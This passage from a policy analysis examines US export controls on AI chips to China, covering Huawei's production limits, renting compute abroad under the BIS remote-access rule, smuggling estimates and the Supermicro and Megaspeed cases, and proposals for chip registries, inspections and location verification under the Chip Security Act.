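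Belfield's count of suppliers suggests that chips should be easier to bring under shared limits than nuclear goods, since many steps of chip production have at most three suppliers. But even a small group can disagree about its aim. A group meant to hold China back needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to roughly share the US view of China, and many Europeans are currently far more worried about Russia. A group meant to keep large numbers of chips from terrorists or reckless developers could admit China, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did in 2004.

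### Does denial build a rival?

Critics say the limits create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, made this argument about chipmaking machines in October 2026, and Nvidia has long made it about chips. Both companies stand to lose sales, but Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's software could improve as more Chinese developers work on Ascend chips.

Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's. In *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. If the American chips approved for China by May had shipped, and most had been H200s, they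 would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's whole year of production.

Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Epoch AI based its estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support. The compute figures below are derived from its numbers.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory other than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
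| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of Huawei's compute this year depends on foreign memory. Most of that memory probably comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is weak, as it admits, because it infers the amount from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte.

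Epoch AI calculates what Huawei could make in later years with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

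That 1% is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips without HBM, which supply more than two-fifths of Huawei's compute in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but plans can change when memory is short. The comparison is also based on arithmetic performance, where Huawei is weakest. Epoch AI puts Huawei at 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more when a finished model is producing text.

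Even so, it is hard to see Huawei matching Nvidia on these figures. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. By then Chinese memory will be more plentiful, and the weakness of each chip will hold Huawei back more. SMIC cannot print much denser circuits without EUV, so Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but the first Ascend chip made this way is not due until 2030.

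*Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, is much more optimistic about China. It expects Chinese companies to stop depending on foreign suppliers for ordinary memory by 2027, and for AI chips and the next generation of HBM by about 2028. Its best evidence is Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI processors, which it says grew almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $7.5 billion that Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) gives for all of 2025, because one quarter would account for well over half the year's sales. The same article says Huawei expects $12 billion in 2026.

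Both sets of figures show strong demand for Huawei's chips. They are weaker evidence of whether it can make enough, and much of its output in 2025 contained foreign dies and memory that it cannot count on getting again. "Breaking free" is also easier than catching up, since China could plausibly make all the parts of an AI chip by 2028 and still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Epoch AI's method is better for estimating how many chips China can make, because it starts from the scarcest component.

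The evidence is less reassuring over a longer period. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for the restricted lithography machines before 2030, but one could arrive later in the 2030s. China is also finding chipmaking methods that the controls don't cover. It can still freely import most of the machines for bonding stacked layers of circuits, chiefly from Dutch and Austrian firms. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year. The controls have almost certainly sped up Chinese investment, though Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before 2022.

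For now, Huawei has enough customers but can't make enough chips, because of the controls on memory, foundries and chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea stopped enforcing their controls, the case for selling Nvidia chips to China would become considerably stronger. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire concludes from Huawei's weakness that the controls on selling chips to China should stay, which is reasonable as long as the controls on Huawei's suppliers stay too.

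Huawei's lag behind Nvidia is also reassuring only to a government that wants to keep a rival behind. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028. But that is about as many as the whole world had when Epoch AI opened its sales database, a little over 15 million. A supplier of that size would be a serious problem for a government worried about how many chips exist outside any monitoring, however much larger Nvidia was.

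### If China sells its chips abroad

Chinese exports would weaken the limits first in the countries that have trouble buying from Nvidia. If Huawei sold a tenth of its 2026 output to one foreign customer, that customer would get about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half a percent of Nvidia's production, but well above the 50,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries over three years.

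Washington has some power over such sales. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules by using Ascend chips, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. A cloud company that also buys from Nvidia would take that warning seriously, but a state-owned company in a country under American sanctions would have little to lose by ignoring it. The legal claim will also weaken as China replaces foreign tools and software.

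For the next year or two, scarcity will probably do more than the law to keep Ascend chips in China, since each chip sold abroad leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. The shortage will ease if Chinese memory production grows as planned. Limits meant to stop the spread of dangerous capability would then need China to agree to refuse the same buyers. Beijing has little reason to agree while it is the main target of the limits, and it may ask for more in return once it has chips to sell.

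## Limiting computing power rented from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an AI chip can rent one in another country. It can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train the model there remotely, and download the finished weights. No chip enters China, so a rule about shipments to China does not apply.

Deals to rent chips abroad can be large. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Tan (2026) describes both deals in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* and notes that many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years. Renting is enough for a developer training a model, though not for an army that wants to put chips inside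 a weapon.

### How much China rents

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access gives China the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or about 22% of its total of 4.6 million. That total combines Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report on the estimate by the Russian news site ServerNews. The institute forecasts that remote access will provide 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027, almost a third, and has urged Washington to tighten the rules on renting.

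ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, so the answer depends a lot on the model. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American AI chips sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts those sold to China, those sold to companies that don't offer cloud services, and those set aside for leading American developers. This leaves about 9 million that customers anywhere could rent. The million that the Institute for Progress attributes to China would be about a ninth of that.

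Rented chips matter more for training than these shares suggest, because they tend to sit in bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a third of its computing power suitable for the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The rented chips are also concentrated in a few places, so inspectors would have few sites to visit. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

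### The data centre rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Besides the country licences for Malaysia and four other countries, it restricts chips for data centres anywhere outside the United States that rent to Chinese companies. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries.

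As with purchases, the test is where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS also expects data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, to catch companies that restructure or spin off a division. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Read literally, this could include a European developer that rents a large cluster and has business customers in Shanghai.

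The 12 million TPP can be in one building or spread across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. An operator therefore can't escape the rule by dividing a 5,000-chip cluster among eight connected sites. A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to combine them over the internet for one training run, but could use them for ten separate experiments or to run finished models.

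The companies that sell chips and servers do much of the work. They have to find out how a data centre screens its customers and be able to give BIS the evidence. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is a sensible way to enforce the rule with few inspectors, because a data centre that wants more chips has to satisfy its supplier.

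The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to Tencent, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this part of the rule has no exemption for data centres that American companies run abroad.

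Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition this licence would exempt them from. In practice, a data centre that already has all its chips risks not getting the next generation.

BIS will decide applications case by case, and according to ChinaTalk it has not stated what it will consider. It expects only about a hundred more applications a year, but it has a record of slow decisions. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the BIS officials who now have to administer it may not have wanted it.

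### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system ranks or suggests things to users, such as the next video on TikTok or a product in an online shop. BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

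The exemption could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance, which needs many chips to recommend videos but also trains language models. A chip that ranks videos during the day and trains a language model at night should lose the exemption, but its shipping documents would be the same as those for a chip that only ranks videos. To avoid relying mainly on the customer's word, BIS could require operators to keep exempt chips in a separate cluster and record what runs on them.

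### What 12 million TPP can do

It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but the National Law Review (2026) calculates that 334 of the newer B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are enough.

The time a cluster needs for a training run is

days = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. At that rate, 758 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

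| Training run | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order | 10²³ | 4 days |
| Limit proposed by Scher and colleagues for a halt | 10²⁴ | 39 days |
| Systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
| General reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

Training in 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Even so, nobody will train a leading general model on the computing power still available without a licence, though it is enough for smaller models. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 hours, which 758 chips could supply in five months. A specialised biological model could be trained within a week.

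The known rentals far exceed the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 45 times the threshold. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s, its cluster had almost seven times the threshold and could have completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight weeks. Tan considers that cluster big enough to fine-tune a frontier model (train an existing one further) but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. The second claim is fair for the largest models, since training Grok 4 on that cluster would have taken more than seven years.

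However, the threshold does not separate large training runs from ordinary use. BIS counts chips whatever their use, except for recommender systems. A company with a popular chatbot may need more than 758 H100s just to answer its users. WilmerHale read the rule to mean that BIS also adds up the chips used by all customers from restricted countries at a data centre. Twenty Chinese start-ups with 40 H100s each would therefore put their data centre over the threshold, though none of them could train a large model.

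BIS could set the threshold ten times higher, at about 7,600 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still take over a year. The higher threshold would be better if the only goal were to stop the largest runs, and Tan similarly suggests that BIS examine applications only for clusters large enough for frontier training. The low threshold makes more sense for keeping China behind, because computing power for running models and for small experiments also helps a rival. It makes little sense as protection against small, dangerous models, which need far fewer than 758 chips.

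### Were some rentals already unlawful?

BIS also announced that some rentals had been breaking the law since 2023. It cited an October 2023 rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Most companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would receive. BIS now maintains that the phrase always covered chips sent abroad on a Chinese company's behalf, including chips for a data centre where that company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

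If a data centre in Malaysia with 2,000 H100s was always going to rent 1,100 of them to ByteDance, BIS would say that the supplier had needed a licence from the start. If it was going to rent ByteDance 900, the older provision would not have applied, but the new rule does.

BIS's reading has some merit, since a data centre built and filled with chips for one Chinese tenant does hold chips "for" that tenant in the everyday sense. But BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 it described the supply of chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A red flag is only a reason to investigate, and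 if BIS had thought that the larger deals already needed a licence, that was the obvious time to say so.

Morrison Foerster calls the assertions about past deals "contestable", which seems right. As recently as May 2026, Tan described the rentals as perfectly legal. BIS's position would be easier to defend if it applied its reading to future shipments and, for past ones, penalized only companies that hid who their tenants were. Otherwise, companies that followed its published advice will have good reason to distrust its next guidance too.

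### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle much of the argument about BIS's authority in future, but not about its authority in the past. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, issue licences for it, and punish violations. BIS could use this power where the use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional committees about planned rules, but would not need their approval.

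The bill would extend BIS's authority to computing provided as a service. At present, BIS must tie its rules to a chip's movement or a change in its use. It can attach conditions to export licences, so it could probably limit renting wherever it already requires a licence. But WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the November rule, and notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority.

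The bill would also cover data centres in the United States. The November rule does not apply to chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia, because they have not left the country, so a Chinese company may rent any number of them. Tan warns that limiting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

The Senate has not passed the bill, and negotiators have not included it among the three chip measures they agreed to attach to the defence bill. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but also stalled in the Senate. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

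### Renting under supervision

Some people who worry about AI safety would rather allow monitored renting than forbid it, as *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposed, because the owner of a rented chip can end the customer's access within minutes.

A cloud provider's billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, so the provider can notice a large run and ask about it without looking at the customer's data. A customer that used 5,000 H100s for 60 days could have performed about 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, and at most 2.5 times as many at full speed. But the provider can't tell from these records whether the customer was training a weather model or a tool for cyberattacks. A customer that uses three providers will also look small to each of them, and its total use will be visible only if all three report to the same authority.

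Finding out what a model is for requires closer monitoring, and customers have reasons to object. Cloud providers are technically able to monitor what their customers run, but they generally say that they don't, partly to protect privacy. Foreign customers have another reason to object, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. Tan counts this as a possible benefit of letting Chinese companies rent computing power, since American intelligence agencies might learn what those companies can do.

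But Tan also thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can see less there. Customers with something to hide will choose the provider that asks the fewest questions, so supervised renting works only if unsupervised renting is hard to get. One option would be to keep the foreign limits and let Chinese companies rent in the United States under strict reporting. That would give the gap for American data centres a purpose, but at the moment nobody has to report anything.

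Customer checks are weak even when providers try to carry them out. A shell company can hide the real owner, and a virtual private network can disguise where users are. Chinese companies may also obtain capacity through intermediaries, as investigators suspect happened with the Singapore company Megaspeed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware. Providers would therefore do most of the checking, at their own expense and at the risk of losing customers.

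Cutting a customer off stops its next training run, but the customer keeps every model it has already downloaded. The threat of a cut-off may also work only once. Tan reports the argument that Washington should save it for a more dangerous moment, because a sudden cut-off would push China to replace American chips faster. But while Washington waits, Chinese companies continue to train models. China might also retaliate against a cut-off. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need for magnets, after the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

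Providers would lose business under either a ban or strict supervision. Even before BIS issued the rule, Oracle dropped a deal with Tencent because American officials objected. Tencent was reportedly going to rent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Data centres that find American conditions too troublesome could install Chinese chips instead, once Huawei has enough to spare. American suppliers could then lose business in Southeast Asia, where Tan expects the data centre market to exceed $30 billion by 2030.

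A ban suits a government that wants to keep China behind, while supervision suits one more worried about dangerous uses. The November rule could lead to either. BIS could grant licences on condition that the data centre names its users, reports large runs and cuts off a customer when ordered to. It already imposes a similar condition on Chinese buyers of the H200, who must screen their remote users. But when ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, BIS returned every application without action. If it treats the new applications the same way, the licence requirement will amount to a ban.

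## Finding chips that have been diverted

Licence rules restrain only the buyers who apply for licences, and a lawful buyer can quietly pass its chips on. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Researchers therefore have to infer the number of diverted chips from indictments, trade records and journalists' conversations with Chinese sellers.

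### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI used evidence from both stages.

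Epoch AI listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared. The alleged total is about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it by much more to account for undetected smuggling.

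The second adjustment is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, though one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. It based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about a quarter) and corporate fraud (about a third). A simplified version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed ones and all the others, then subtracts a fifth for reporting errors, leaving about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The true total would be about 600,000 if 25% of diverted compute is detected, 1.5 million if 10% is, and only about 190,000 if 80% is. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this side of the estimate.

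For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year each. It added about a fifth for chips that companies bring in without using these sellers. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

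Epoch AI then averaged the two results, giving more weight to the one from the diversion side. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two results are mostly unrelated. They are probably somewhat related, since both results draw on a few of the same cases and rely on a small number of newspaper investigations, so the real uncertainty is likely wider than the published interval.

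Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. CNAS estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended that estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, powerful models. The three estimates support each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

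In October 2026 Nvidia described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which the alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the compute China has imported lawfully or made itself. At the other extreme, a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites a claim by Culper Research that China still accounted for over 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the company's 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller, so it gains if Nvidia's shares fall, and its figure combines smuggling with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may be lawful.

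### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors have indicted several of its employees and arrested an executive. They allege that the employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent most of them to China through brokers. Epoch AI estimates that about 80,000 chips reached China this way. Prosecutors give a firm figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers arrived, so Epoch AI's estimate allows for anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion worth reaching China.

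Nvidia denies knowing about the scheme. In a statement to Tom's Hardware, reported in *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, the company said that strict compliance is a top priority and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren were unconvinced and asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending every active licence to export Nvidia's advanced chips to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

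Megaspeed, a Singapore company, runs data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in storage or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore counted anywhere from none to all of them as smuggled.

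According to a timeline of the case published by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

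Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. Nvidia maintains that an investigation in 2025 debunked the claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), which also reports a separate Singaporean inquiry into corporate fraud. But the US Justice Department's investigation was still open in November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection.

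Trade records have added to the suspicion. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* relays a New York Times finding that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips and technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that some of Megaspeed's imports came after Nvidia says it had cut the company off. This may be because Megaspeed also bought from Aivres, a server maker that would not automatically have to follow Nvidia's list. These purchases don't prove diversion, because the chips could all be running in Malaysia, but they give investigators a total to compare with the chips they can find.

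### Registries and chain of custody

A chip registry, a central record of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, would allow that comparison for every buyer. Companies would have to update the record when a chip moves. The number of entries would be manageable, since American states register far more new cars each year than the about six million AI chips that Nvidia makes.

Someone also has to be responsible for each entry. If every owner reports only on the chips it currently holds, a chip that has passed through three companies can go untracked. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. That body would know where each chip is supposed to be, however often it changes owners.

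A registry relies on companies to report their chips accurately. An owner who has sold chips to a smuggler can keep reporting them as present, and chips that were already abroad when the registry opened might never be added.

A chain of custody is a record of who held the chips at each handover between the factory and the data centre, so that investigators can tell where a shipment went missing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This is expensive and open to abuse, and it would be very hard to do for millions of chips. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they consider likely to be diverted, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in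 His Export Control* (2025) reported, citing Reuters.

Custody records fail when the people who sign them are helping to divert the chips. In the Supermicro case, the accused worked for the company that built and sold the servers, so its paperwork would have been a poor safeguard. Custody records also normally end at delivery, so they don't cover a buyer's resale of the chips a year later.

### Unannounced inspection

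An inspector who has a registry does not need to count every chip in a building. They can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those units. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* serial numbers includes at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, even in a data centre with 100,000 chips. At Megaspeed, where 37% of the imported chips were unaccounted for, a random sample of ten serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them, provided the sample was drawn from all the chips it had bought.

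The operator must not know about the visit in advance, or they could borrow equipment or remove anything incriminating. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill now before Congress because it mentions only "periodic" audits, which could follow a fixed schedule. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with short-notice ones.

A single inspection is weak evidence of where chips will be a month later, and the inspector may be checking for something other than diversion. A broker in Epoch AI's database arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's staff came to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

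Inspection is the best way to find out what is in a particular data centre, but BIS could visit only a small fraction of foreign data centres in a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. American officials also generally need the host government's consent to inspect, and a government that wants more data centres may be slow to give it.

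### Location verification

Software could check far more chips, by timing how long each one takes to answer a message. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and records the time. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

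distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply within one millisecond therefore places the chip within about 100 km of the landmark.

The reply time gives only an upper limit on a chip's distance, and usually a loose one. Cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so a chip that replies in five milliseconds could be anywhere within 500 km. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. If BIS required chips in Johor to answer within five milliseconds, honest owners should have little trouble complying, but a chip in Shenzhen could not comply. The method works well for confirming that a chip is near where it should be, but it doesn't locate missing chips.

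Location verification needs fairly little equipment. AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 landmarks would cover the world and that a firmware update could add the function to chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that setting up such a scheme and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a working prototype on an H100 that a small team of generalist software engineers built in a few weeks from readily available software. In principle, the same approach could locate chips that Nvidia has already exported.

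CSET is more cautious. It compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that timed pings backed by physical inspections would work best. It judged pings more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, or inspections by video or mail, and cheaper than physical inspection as the number of chips grows. It considers the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

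The IAPS figure is for a software scheme, and much of the expense may come from following up the results. A smuggler has no reason to let a diverted chip respond, so investigators will usually have to look for missing replies. But chips that haven't been diverted also fail to respond when they are in storage, under repair or on a network with no outside connection. If 1% of six million chips failed to respond in a month, someone would have to account for 60,000 of them. Many would be in the same few buildings, which would make this easier, but without a registry nobody would know which chips should have responded.

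The secret key is another weak point. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, after which the reply would no longer show where the chip is. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but it is still a proof of concept.

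Knowing a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's regional customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. Its response time to a ping would be the same in both cases. To identify remote users, officials still need the data centre's customer records.

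### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The details below come from the version offered to the House in June (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final text, which is to become part of the pending defence bill, was not yet public in early December, but Eastland reports that negotiators made minimal changes.

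The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. It could accept any of four kinds:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- statements from an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server
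- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce could choose different methods for different regions and companies, which matches CSET's advice to let industry try several approaches before BIS settles on one. The law could therefore require daily pings in Malaysia or little more than an annual form. The form would still be demanding, because an American company would have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

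If the president signs the defence bill in late December 2026, the deadlines would fall roughly as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to use | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes the rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms for the first time | 2 years | December 2028 |
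| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman points out that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement and wants Commerce to act well before the new deadlines. A year is defensible for the basic requirement, because Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could introduce in about that time. Waiting until 2030 for improvements is harder to justify, since several new generations of chips will probably have shipped by then.

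The wording on missing chips has also become weaker. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but under the June text the rule "may" include one. Because a diverted chip will most often show up as a missing reply, this duty is arguably the most useful part of the scheme, and Commerce should include it even if the law doesn't require it. The registry is also optional, though Rehman would make it compulsory, partly because its records could later help to verify an international treaty.

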